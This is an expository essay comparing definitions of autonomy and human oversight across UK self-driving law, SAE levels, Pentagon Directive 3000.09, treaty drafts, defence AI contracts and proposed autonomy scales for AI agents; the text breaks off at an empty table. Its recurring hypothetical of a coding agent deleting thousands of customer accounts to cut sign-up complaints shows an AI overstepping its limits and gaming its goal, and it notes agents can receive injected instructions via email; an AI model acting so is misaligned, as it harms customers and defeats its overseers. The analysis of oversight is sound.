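The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a legal test instead of the levels. A vehicle passes if its maker designed it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. It travels autonomously if equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to step in immediately. A Level 2 system that needs a driver to watch therefore fails the test, however well it drives.

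Design intent still counts under the Act, but the vehicle must also be capable of what its maker intended. The government, rather than the maker, decides whether it is when authorising the vehicle. It will judge vehicles against a statement of safety principles, now in draft in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). Authorisation also covers particular places and circumstances, so the Act keeps something like SAE's operating domain.

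The Act creates the role of "user-in-charge" for cars that may still need a person. The user-in-charge is in the vehicle and in a position to control it, but is not controlling it while an authorised feature is on. They can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself, but remain responsible for such things as insurance. If the car issues a "transition demand", they have a set period in which to take over, after which the protection ends. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", is responsible for how the car behaves. If there is no user-in-charge, a licensed operator has to oversee the vehicle.

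The Act adopts many recommendations from the law commissions of England and Scotland, as the Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* notes. The commissions regarded SAE's six levels as a useful vocabulary for engineers, but the levels don't settle who is legally responsible. For that, the commissions wanted a rule that courts could apply, under which either a person or the car is driving. They were also concerned about whether people could take over after they had stopped paying attention. They recommended that nobody should rely on a user-in-charge to respond without a clear demand that the person can see, hear and feel, and that leaves enough time to work out what is going on.

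This conflicts with J3016, in which SAE expects the person in a Level 3 car to react to a burst tyre without any request. Under the commissions' approach, a car that depends on that reaction is not self-driving. Their rule requires less of the person and more of the manufacturer, which seems right when the law has just allowed that person to stop watching. It also means that a Level 3 label doesn't establish whether a car qualifies as self-driving, since one Level 3 system might come to a safe stop after a burst tyre and another might not.

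Most of this has not yet been put into practice. The Act received Royal Assent on 20 May 2024, and the consultation on ten draft safety principles closed on 9 September 2026, according to a summary by the law firm CMS, *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The principles require a car to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) expects the statement of principles to go before Parliament in 2027. The minister responsible expects the full framework by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote's summary, *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026).

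A 2018 law already allowed ministers to list vehicles as automated, but Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026) noted in June 2026 that the list was still empty. Nobody in Britain has therefore acted as a user-in-charge on an ordinary journey, and there is no evidence of how well people will respond to transition demands under the new rules. Much more is known about how Level 2 arrangements fail, because American drivers have been using those systems for years.

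### What an AI agent lacks

J3016 can rely on several features of driving that a general-purpose agent doesn't share. The most basic is that driving is a single task with a settled list of parts, and SAE leaves the choice of destination to the person, at least for ordinary cars. The company's coding agent might be told to "reduce complaints about sign-up" and would then choose its own goals along the way, such as rewriting a form, deleting old accounts, or writing to customers. Asking who watches the road works because everyone knows roughly what a road hazard looks like, but there is no comparable list of hazards for reducing sign-up complaints.

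An operating domain is easier to supply, at least in part, because the company can use permissions to confine the agent to one set of files, a test copy of the database and office hours. But restricting the agent's tools doesn't fully determine the situations it will face. An agent that may read customers' emails can receive any instruction that a customer, or someone pretending to be one, writes. Removing the limits wouldn't make the agent equivalent to Level 5 either, because Level 5 means driving wherever a typically skilled driver could, and no typically skilled person does everything that a general-purpose agent might attempt.

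Agents also have no equivalent of a driver's seat. A car's layout usually makes it obvious who is supposed to take over, and that person has passed a driving test and could be hurt in a crash. The company can name someone to take over from its agent, but it has to do so deliberately and make sure that the person is at work and understands a task that may have been running for six hours.

A driver who takes over from an automated car can usually stop it at the side of the road. Stopping an AI agent is safe while it is editing a separate copy of the code, but stopping it halfway through moving customer records from one database to another may leave some records in both places and others in neither. Before assigning anyone to take over, the company would have to work out where the agent can safely stop in each kind of task and how to get it to that point.

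## Defence definitions of autonomy and human judgment

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons does not use levels of autonomy, although American engineers devised one of the most elaborate scales of autonomy for military robots. The rule relies on a single threshold, whether a weapon can select and attack targets without further human involvement, and on a phrase about human judgment that has no scale.

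### ALFUS and the Defense Science Board

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, began work in 2003 on Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS). A working group led by Hui-Min Huang set out to score drones and robotic vehicles on three axes. Human independence measures how little the robot needs its operator, judged by evidence such as how often the operator has to step in. Mission complexity reflects the number of subtasks and decisions, and environmental complexity covers factors such as terrain, obstacles and weather.

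ALFUS scores systems on independence, mission and environment, whereas SAE's levels leave the environment to a separate statement of the operating domain. An airport shuttle on an enclosed track would score high on independence but low on environment, which would distinguish it from a robot that crosses a city. ALFUS also has a summary scale from 0 to 10, which can hide such differences. If the three axes count equally, a drone that scores 9 for independence, 2 for mission and 1 for environment averages 4, as does a vehicle that scores 2, 5 and 5. The drone flies alone over an empty field, while the vehicle's operator steers it through a ruined town. A rule for "level 4 systems" would treat them alike. ALFUS has no separate axis for harm, so arming the drone need not change its score.

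The Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, recommended in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (July 2012) that the department abandon the debate over levels. The board thought levels focused attention on the computer, although results depend on how the computer and its operators work together. It also noted that one system can be at several levels at once, because a person may control some functions while the machine handles others. Bradshaw and his co-authors drew on this review in their critique of levels.

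In their place, the board proposed examining each system in three ways. Designers would ask which decisions belong to the machine and which to people at each rank, from the vehicle's operator up to the mission commander. They would ask how that division changes between phases of a mission, such as launch and search. They would also make trade-offs explicit, such as whether to tune the system for expected conditions or make it resilient to surprises.

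These are better design questions than "what level is it?", and a company could ask them about its coding agent. But the answers describe one system at length, and a rule has to state which systems it covers.

### The threshold in Directive 3000.09

Four months later the Department of Defense issued such a rule, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). In the annotated guide *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the drafting group, calls the January 2023 edition the directive's first major update. That edition, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), classifies weapons by who selects the target.

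Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. It may still find and track possible targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and home in on them.

If an operator selects one tank and fires a missile that steers itself there, the missile is semi-autonomous. The same missile is autonomous if the operator sends it into a valley to attack any tank of a certain model, because under the directive a particular formation of tanks is a specific target group but a model of tank is not.

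An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is one that a person can stop before it does "unacceptable levels of damage". Such a weapon has a human on the loop, but the directive still classes it as autonomous rather than semi-autonomous.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon by its ability to select and engage targets, but a semi-autonomous weapon by its makers' intent that it engage only targets an operator has selected. A missile whose software can choose targets, but whose makers intend it only for targets that people have chosen, seems to meet both definitions. The directive's flow chart settles such cases by intent, exempting a weapon from senior review if the department intends to use it only as a semi-autonomous one. The classification therefore depends partly on intended use, as it does with SAE's levels. The directive does hold commanders to that use, because they need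 specific approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that would require review.

### Which weapons need senior review

Autonomous weapons generally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. Before development, the officials check that the design allows for human judgment, keeps engagements within an intended time and area, and accounts for risks to people and things that aren't targets. Before fielding, they check, among other things, that testing has shown engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings change substantially.

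Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones by attacking objects. Autonomous weapons are also exempt if they apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects, as some forms of jamming do. For bases and crewed vehicles, the exemption covers attacks that are too fast or too numerous for slower defences. C-RAM defends against such attacks, and its operators barely have time to react. The exemption therefore relies on supervision when supervisors have the least time. It is still defensible, because the weapon shoots at rockets and waiting would endanger the people it protects.

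A unit breaches these rules if it fields a new autonomous weapon that searches for and attacks vehicles when no senior official has approved the weapon or waived the review. Anyone with the files can establish such a breach, but few outsiders have them. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports a Pentagon spokesperson as saying that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

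The directive specifies who must approve a weapon and what they must check. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the 2023 update, told reporters, including Breaking Defense, that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

An official told the Department of Defense's news service that the 2023 edition was "a clarification, not a major change". That is mostly right, but several changes affect the human role.

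| Point | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose intervention an autonomous weapon can do without | "a human operator" | "an operator" |
| An autonomous weapon that a person can stop | "human-supervised" | "operator-supervised" |
| What a semi-autonomous weapon must retain over the choice of targets | "human control" | "operator control" |
| Target selection | The "determination" that a target is to be engaged | The "identification" of a target for engagement |
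| Specific target group | No definition | A discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks |
| When the weapon can't finish an engagement as intended | Stop, or seek "human operator input" | Stop, or obtain "operator input", with limits on area as well as time |
| Lost communications | A semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform must not start choosing its own targets | No separate rule |
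| What testing must achieve | "ensure" that the weapon works as anticipated | "provide sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Urgent waiver of senior review | Can't cover the legal review | Has no such exception |
| Overall standard | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | The same words |

The removal of "human" changes little, because both editions define an operator as a person. But it does make the directive depend more on that glossary definition. If a later edition let software count as an operator, many of the directive's references to operators would no longer necessarily mean a human, even if their wording stayed the same.

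The change in the definition of "target selection" matters more. Determining that a target is to be engaged means making a decision, while the new wording, identifying a target for engagement, could mean only picking it out. The text supports two readings. One widens the directive's reach, because software that produces a list of things to strike is now selecting targets. The other lowers what the operator must do, because a person who points to a dot on the screen has identified a target without necessarily having judged whether to attack it. The directive also lets semi-autonomous weapons identify "potential targets", which is hard to distinguish from identifying targets for engagement when an operator accepts every suggestion.

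The 2012 edition required that a semi-autonomous weapon on a drone be unable to start choosing targets if it lost its link to the operator. The 2023 edition omits this rule, but the omission matters less than it appears. A weapon with any mode intended to operate autonomously falls outside the 2023 edition's semi-autonomous exemption, so a drone built to choose targets on its own after losing contact would normally need senior review. The older rule still had the advantage of making every designer consider a lost link.

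Similarly, the 2023 waiver applies only to the senior review. The directive separately requires the armed services to conduct legal reviews of the weapons they buy or modify, and the waiver does not mention that requirement. But any one of four officials can now request a waiver, whereas the 2012 text listed three officials, joined by "and".

Some changes tighten the rules. Under the definition of a specific target group, an operator cannot "select" every tank of one type and call the weapon semi-autonomous. The 2023 edition also requires the controls to show operators which actions they must perform and which the system will perform. People who oversee AI agents would benefit from the same information.

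### How much judgment is appropriate

The directive uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but doesn't list any levels. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, the US government explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, and that the right amount of judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. It added that people can exercise judgment over the use of force without manually controlling the weapon, by deciding how, when, where and why to use it.

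Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the new edition missed a chance to clear up this ambiguity. The directive doesn't establish how much a commander must know about a target area before releasing a weapon into it. It requires an engagement to stay within a time and area "consistent with commander and operator intentions", so a week-long search for targets would meet that requirement if the commander intended it. Operators must get understandable controls and feedback on the system's status, but the directive sets no minimum for how much information they get about what the weapon is about to hit.

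Some Pentagon officials have overstated how much human control Directive 3000.09 requires. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says he was wrong. In June 2026 a defence official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". Neither edition of the directive contains that phrase, and both define a category of weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human input.

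The official may have meant that somebody always decides to activate the weapon. That would be true, but it is close to the argument that a human is always in the loop because a human wrote the code.

The directive excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and, expressly since 2023, systems that aren't weapons. Horowitz told DefenseScoop that cyber capabilities were already subject to other policies (*Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, points out that the directive doesn't bind the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

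The exclusion of non-weapons matters for AI agents. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, argues that people still read the definition as covering physical weapons that fly and explode, even though the software that assigns their targets may be making the important choice. Bondar and Mande want "autonomous weapon system" to cover any agent that can select and engage targets without further intervention, including software that commands other weapons. This is consistent with the directive, which tests what a system does rather than what it is made of. But they also describe the scope as any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which is much wider and could include an agent that schedules fuel deliveries.

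### The 2026 revision

The directive did not change in 2025. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which gave the defence secretary 90 days, until early September, to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. The 2023 definitions were still under discussion in late July, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued for an update and complained that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

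In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democrat from Arizona, asked how the department would limit the risks of revising its autonomous weapons policy if the revision shortened testing or curtailed operators' ability to exercise judgment. He also warned that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded weapons into causing an incident that cost the United States its access to foreign bases, as DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported.

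The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to make the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" more specific. Its draft defence bill, finished on 10 June, keeps the phrase and adds requirements, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Human operators must be able to supervise the system and to intervene or end its operation. The system must have a fail-safe that allows manual control, give its controllers adequate monitoring data, and record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The House committee's version is less detailed and defers more to the Pentagon.

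Liang presents the Senate list as an elaboration of the principle, whereas NOTUS reports that the bill doesn't detail what human judgment would look like. Both are right, because the bill lists the equipment and records that make judgment possible but doesn't specify how carefully anyone must think before using them. An inspector could check for a missing stop control or an empty log. The bill is still a large improvement, because an investigator with good records can at least reconstruct what the operator saw and how long they took.

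### British and Chinese thresholds

Other governments have defined autonomy differently, and their definitions greatly affected what they had to regulate. In a 2011 doctrine note on unmanned aircraft, Britain's Ministry of Defence defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". Such a system could perceive its surroundings and choose a course of action without depending on human oversight. The note classed anything less capable as automated. The ministry kept this definition in its 2017 doctrine, which also stated that such machines did not yet exist and that Britain had no intention of developing armed ones.

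Because the threshold was so high, Britain could have built a missile that searched an area and chose its own targets without breaking its promise, as long as the missile didn't understand anyone's intent. In 2018, a House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence objected that the definition differed from those of most other governments and asked for a change. In December 2023, another Lords committee reported that the government had no operational definition.

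The old definition, which is based on understanding higher-level intent, also suits newer systems poorly. It could now include a harmless office agent that is told to "reduce complaints about sign-up" and works out sensible steps, since the agent can reasonably be said to understand that intent. It could also exclude a lethal missile that hunts radars, because the missile has no such understanding.

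China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which its 2022 working paper for the UN talks described by five features. They are lethal, act without human intervention or control throughout the task, can't be stopped once started, kill regardless of conditions and targets, and learn from their surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five, any weapon with an off switch would fall outside the ban. Few armies would want a weapon without one, so the ban would cover almost nothing that anyone plans to build.

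China's paper describes acceptable weapons as ones that stay under human control, that people can suspend at any time, and that comply with the laws of war. A weapon that nobody can recall but that attacks only warships fits neither this description nor the paper's description of unacceptable weapons. The paper calls for a ban on unacceptable weapons, so the ban would not cover weapons that fit neither description.

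Under the US directive, a munition that circles over an area, attacks any enemy radar it detects, and lets its operator call it off is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. It needs senior review unless the military uses it only for one of the exempt kinds of defence. The same munition was not autonomous under the old British definition, and it is not unacceptable under the Chinese criteria, read together.

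### Meaningful human control

Campaigners who found both "autonomy" and "in the loop" inadequate proposed a different standard. Article 36, a British organisation that works to limit harm from weapons, introduced "meaningful human control" in 2013 in a response to UK policy. In a 2016 paper, Heather Roff and Article 36's Richard Moyes explained the term through two cases they thought most people would reject. In the first, a machine applies force with no human control. In the second, a person like DiNapoli's button-presser fires on a signal without understanding the situation. The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude the second case, which "a human in the loop" allows.

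In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave meaningful human control a philosophical basis by adapting a theory of moral responsibility to derive two conditions for it.

The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The tracing condition requires the system's actions to be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or operating it. That person must be in a position to understand both what the system can do and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for its effects.

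Suppose the company's coding agent deletes thousands of old accounts because that reduces complaints about sign-up. It fails the tracking condition because its actions respond to the number of complaints, not to the reasons anyone wanted fewer. If nobody at the company was in a position to know that the agent could delete accounts, it also fails the tracing condition. Adding an employee who clicks "approve" wouldn't necessarily fix either failure.

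Surprisingly, a system can meet both of the account's conditions with nobody watching it. A well-designed machine whose makers understand it may be under more meaningful control than one with an inattentive supervisor. The account seems right about responsibility but is less useful as an oversight requirement, because checking whether a system tracks human reasons takes more than a log of one successful mission. It requires testing how the system would behave across many situations, including ones where the obvious action is wrong.

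Legal scholar Rebecca Crootof's *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016) describes three imaginary states that all endorse the phrase but interpret it differently. One requires informed human approval of every action, another requires only that a person can veto actions, and the third considers the original programming sufficient control. Crootof thought this ambiguity was useful because it could win the phrase broad support and let its meaning develop. But she worried that states might settle on a meaning that weakened existing protections, so she argued that the laws of war should set a minimum for any interpretation.

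A group of government experts has been working on a draft under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. The 2025 versions define a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify or select a target, and engage it, without human intervention in those tasks. This is close to the US threshold and would cover the radar-hunting munition. The drafts describe the human role as "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the US term "judgment" with the campaigners' term "control". The qualifier "context-appropriate" leaves open how much of either is needed.

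### The contracts with Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2026 these definitions became part of a commercial dispute. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring companies that sell AI models to the department to accept "any lawful use". Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions, including labelling the company a supply-chain risk.

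Anthropic's restriction doesn't depend on the directive. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans out of the loop entirely and automate the selection and engagement of targets. He didn't oppose them permanently, but argued that current models were not reliable enough. His definition resembles the Pentagon's, but the two differ on the radar-hunting munition. Under the directive, it is autonomous even though its operator can call it off. It may not be "fully" autonomous in Amodei's sense, because an operator who can call it off is arguably still on the loop. Anthropic would have needed to settle whether its restriction covered such weapons before anyone could enforce it.

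OpenAI reached its own agreement at the end of February and published some of the wording. The contract allows the system to be used for all lawful purposes, but not "to independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. It also cites Directive 3000.09, dated 25 January 2023, for the duty to test AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems before deployment.

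The promise about directing weapons is weak because it applies only where another rule already requires human control. The obvious candidate is the directive, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". Its 2023 edition mentions operator control over the choice of targets only as a condition for classing a weapon as semi-autonomous. If three senior officials approve a weapon that chooses its own targets, the directive doesn't require a human to control each choice, so the promise wouldn't clearly forbid using OpenAI's model to direct that weapon.

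The testing promise is firmer because the directive has detailed testing requirements and the contract cites a dated edition of it. OpenAI has said that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen its protections. The dated citation supports that reading for testing, but the clause on directing weapons refers only to "Department policy". The Pentagon can rewrite that policy without asking Congress, and three months later the president ordered it to rewrite the main policy.

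OpenAI also promised to supply its models only through the cloud and not to install them on devices such as drones. This protection doesn't depend on the directive's terms, and an engineer could check it. The promise would keep the model out of a missile's guidance computer. But if Bondar and Mande are right that the important decisions are moving to software that assigns targets to many weapons at once, a model running in a data centre could make those decisions.

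The June memorandum also gives companies less room to insist on their own definitions. It directs agency heads to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the administration's policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026).

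## Autonomy levels proposed for AI agents

Despite the Defense Science Board's advice to abandon levels, people writing about AI agents have proposed at least half a dozen numbered scales since 2023. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, University of Washington, 2025) defines five levels, each named after what the user does, and several later frameworks build on this scale.

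### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without the user's involvement. They illustrate this by giving one agent the same request at every level. The user wants help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The model, tools and computer also stay the same.

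| Level | User's role | How the agent handles the request | Controls the user must have |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and leads the research. The agent suggests search terms, summarises reports on request and completes lines of code | Managing the plan, and invoking or approving each action |
| L2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work | Taking over from the agent or handing work back, with a shared record of progress |
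| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the user which literature to explore and whether its references are reliable | Giving detailed feedback, beyond approving or refusing |
| L4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it needs a login or wants a decision confirmed | Approving consequential actions, under conditions the user can set |
| L5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report | An emergency off switch |

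An L2 user who sees the agent inventing references can take over and finish that part themselves. An L3 user can pause the agent and ask for changes, but may be unable to take control or edit its work freely. At L4, the user also loses most of their say in how the agent does the work. An L3 agent might ask what the report should look like, whereas an L4 agent chooses bullet points and asks the user to approve or reject that choice.

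The company's coding agent, which edits files freely but waits for approval before a release, is at L4. Feng and colleagues put Devin, a commercial coding agent, at L4 as of June 2025, and GitHub's coding agent at L3. They are wary of L5, where small errors can compound over many steps with nobody to correct them. They would consider it for agents in a sealed test environment, or for material so complex that a user's corrections would make the result worse.

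Feng and colleagues define the "user" as whoever makes the initial request, whether human or AI. If another agent gives the coding agent its tasks and approves its releases, the coding agent is still at L4, even though no person has reviewed its work. A rule meant to guarantee human approval at L4 would therefore need a separate requirement that the approver be human.

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" argues that autonomy is a design decision, separate from the agent's capability and operating environment. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run alone on a simple task. This is clearly right about lowering autonomy, since a developer can always add a pause for the user's input. Raising it is harder, because an agent that can't do the job alone will fail if the pauses are removed. Such an agent would still be at L5, the highest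 level, by definition, but a developer would have no good reason to choose that level for it.

The claim is useful for oversight because it makes someone responsible for an agent's autonomy level. A company can't excuse a missing approval step by saying that its agent has become too advanced to need one.

### Scales that describe the agent

Authors disagree about whether to define autonomy as an absence of oversight or as an ability. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) notes that both definitions are in use and sets out separate levels for each. Feng and colleagues measure autonomy by how little the developer involves the user, while some other scales come closer to measuring ability.

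An early example is *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which ranks AI systems by performance and generality. Morris and colleagues hoped their levels would provide a common language, as the driving levels had. They also defined six levels of autonomy named after the AI's role: no AI, tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent.

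Their scheme links autonomy to capability. Feng and colleagues criticise it for suggesting that powerful capabilities help only at the higher levels. But according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, greater capability makes new ways for people and AI to work together possible without determining which of them to use. That choice depends on context, including safety.

The two scales also use the same words for different parties. In Morris and colleagues' scale, the consultant is the AI, which a person calls on for advice, while in Feng and colleagues' scale it is the user, whom the agent calls on. A policy that allowed only "consultant-level" agents would permit an adviser under the first scale and an agent that does most of the work under the second.

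Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) adapted SAE's levels of driving automation to AI agents in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. They define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control, and grade it from A.0 to A.5. An A.1 agent can do a single automated task. An A.2 agent can do a range of tasks, but the person it works for must be ready to take control at any time. An A.3 agent does most tasks alone and relies on that person for critical decisions. An A.4 agent can do everything alone in certain circumstances, and a person oversees it in all others. An A.5 agent does everything without oversight.

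The SAE levels lost much of their precision when they were adapted to AI agents. General-purpose agents have no settled list of tasks like the one for driving, so nobody can say what "the majority of tasks" means for them. The "certain circumstances" in A.4 can also be left unstated, whereas SAE's operating domain must be specified.

In a car, moving from Level 3 to Level 4 frees the person from any duty. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, by contrast, argue that oversight of AI agents should get stronger as autonomy grows, so an A.1 agent may need only periodic review, while an A.4 agent may need continuous monitoring and a means of override. This is reasonable, because an agent can act independently and still make mistakes. But a manager who knows the driving levels could easily take A.4 to mean that nobody has to monitor the agent.

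Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate agents on efficacy (how much an agent can change its surroundings), goal complexity and generality as well as autonomy. In their examples, AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools are both at autonomy level A.3, although AlphaGo can only play a board game and Claude can operate a computer. The efficacy scale separates them, with AlphaGo at 1 out of 5 and Claude at 3.

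The efficacy score combines the size of an agent's effects with the type of environment it acts in, which can be simulated, physical or "mediated". In a mediated environment, the agent affects the world only through people. The coding agent fits none of these types well. A live customer database isn't a simulation or a physical object, and no person stands between the agent and the data. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have the same difficulty classifying Claude, which they treat as mostly mediated but able to act more directly by calling other software. They say the scale needs refining, perhaps by adding speed and reversibility.

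### One agent near both ends of the scale

Suppose the company also uses a copy of its coding agent to read the day's error reports every night and post a summary on an internal page. The copy can't change anything else, and nobody can steer it while it runs, although developers can read its log or switch it off.

This agent is at L5, the top of Feng and colleagues' scale, because the user has no part in the work. It is at A.1, near the bottom of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, because it does a single automated task. Morris and colleagues would presumably call it a tool, the lowest level on their scale that involves any AI, because people use it to automate a dull part of their jobs.

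All three answers are defensible because one scale measures the user's involvement, another measures how much work the system can do by itself, and the third measures the AI's role. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) uses a different scale, whose levels rise as users provide less input and developers write less of the code, leaving the agent more control over how it operates.

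Scoring the nightly agent on the job it does seems closer to what Kasirzadeh and Gabriel intended than scoring it on what its model can do elsewhere, since they point out that a single model's profile can vary hugely with its tools and surroundings. The second method would put the agent at A.3 or above on their scale.

The choice of scale would matter a great deal to a regulator. A law that imposed its strictest duties at L5 would apply them to the nightly agent, which can do little harm, but not to the L4 agent, which can send faulty software to every customer.

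### Ability and permission

Some newer frameworks deal with this by splitting the scale. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) compare agents to employees, who may be able to do something and still need a manager's approval. Their framework, from ExxonMobil, gives each system two levels. Capability runs from C1, a model that returns a result when called, to C5, a system that could run an entire operation. Allowed autonomy runs from A1 ("hands on"), where a person invokes every task, to A5 ("mind off"), where people only set policies.

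Reviewers first assess a system's capability, which limits the autonomy level it can be given. A system at capability level C3, for example, can be given autonomy level A3 at most. Reviewers then consider whether the risk is acceptable and choose a lower autonomy level if it isn't. If the risk is too high even at A1, the system needs a redesign.

Zheng and colleagues describe two systems that the company holds one level below the cap. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can plan and carry out a whole repair (C4), but a supervisor approves its consequential actions (A3) because a misjudged repair could corrupt dependent data. The other helps engineers review about 20,000 field reports a year. It can complete tasks by itself (C3) but may only advise (A2), partly because nobody can undo a wrong equipment choice once the equipment is down the well.

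These cases show that a large company can use the distinction to deliberately restrict an agent. They are weaker evidence that reviewers apply the levels consistently, because Zheng and colleagues have not yet studied how reviewers' judgments vary.

A3 is also imprecise about when a person must approve an action, which is the point most important to oversight. At this level, each action must have human approval, be reversible, or come with some way of limiting the damage, so an A3 agent might wait for approval before every action or before none.

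### The reach of an agent's actions

Feng and colleagues distinguished autonomy from "agency", which depends on the agent's tools, but did not define levels for agency. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) keeps their five user roles and adds five levels of agency based on the reach of an agent's actions.

| Agency level | What the agent can do |
|---|---|
| L1 | Reason and write from the material it receives |
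| L2 | Use safe internal tools, such as a program that checks forms |
| L3 | Read outside sources without changing them |
| L4 | Make changes that are cheap to undo, such as drafts |
| L5 | Make changes that are costly to undo, such as payments |

This scheme accounts for reversibility, which the ten-level scale omits. The autonomy level determines whether a person must approve an action, but whether anyone can undo it depends on the action itself. The nightly agent has L5 autonomy but only L3 agency, a combination that Safin and Balta consider workable even under strict rules. The coding agent has L4 autonomy, but its agency is L5 because recalling a faulty release is costly.

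Some researchers argue that giving an agent more autonomy generally requires giving up some human control, since a person has fewer chances to correct an agent that acts alone. They list six ways to adjust the balance. For example, a designer can add a checkpoint where the agent always stops, or have the agent save its changes as drafts until someone makes them final.

One of Safin and Balta's worked examples is a public-sector system that sorts incoming documents and emails them to the right department. Its designers considered having an expert approve each email, but dropped this checkpoint as the system became more accurate and had it request help only when its confidence was low. Safin and Balta count the emails as reversible because recipients can catch mistakes. That seems generous when a misdirected document contains personal data, since the wrong office has already seen it. Classifying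 an action as reversible therefore still requires someone to judge what counts as undoing it.

Safin and Balta also kept the name of the top role, "L5 observer", but gave it more power. Their observer can intervene, whereas Feng and colleagues' observer can only switch the agent off. Two companies could therefore both truthfully report an "L5 observer" while giving that person very different powers.

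### INSYTE's eight axes

Porter and colleagues split the scale furthest, with eight axes in INSYTE. Two cover the system's design (how little of its behaviour the engineers specified, and how well it adapts), two cover the breadth and depth of its functions, and two cover the diversity and pace of change of its environment. The last two are independence from intervention and from oversight. Each axis has six levels, which gives 6⁸ = 1,679,616 possible profiles.

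The two independence axes are the most useful for oversight. Porter and colleagues fault Kasirzadeh and Gabriel for merging them, because a system may need little intervention while the law still requires someone to watch it closely. At 0 on the oversight axis, people monitor the system constantly; at 3, they assess each job when it ends; and at 5, they investigate only after something has gone wrong.

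Suppose two companies run the same nightly agent. Developers read its log every morning at the first company but only after an accident at the second. The agent scores 5 for independence from intervention at both, but its oversight score is 3 at the first and 5 at the second. Feng and colleagues' scale puts it at L5 in both companies.

### Which parts of a requirement the levels fill

The table below compares what a level in each framework specifies about the six items of an oversight requirement. It leaves out safeguards that the authors recommend separately from the levels.

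| Framework | Who oversees | Which actions | Information | Power | Speed | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
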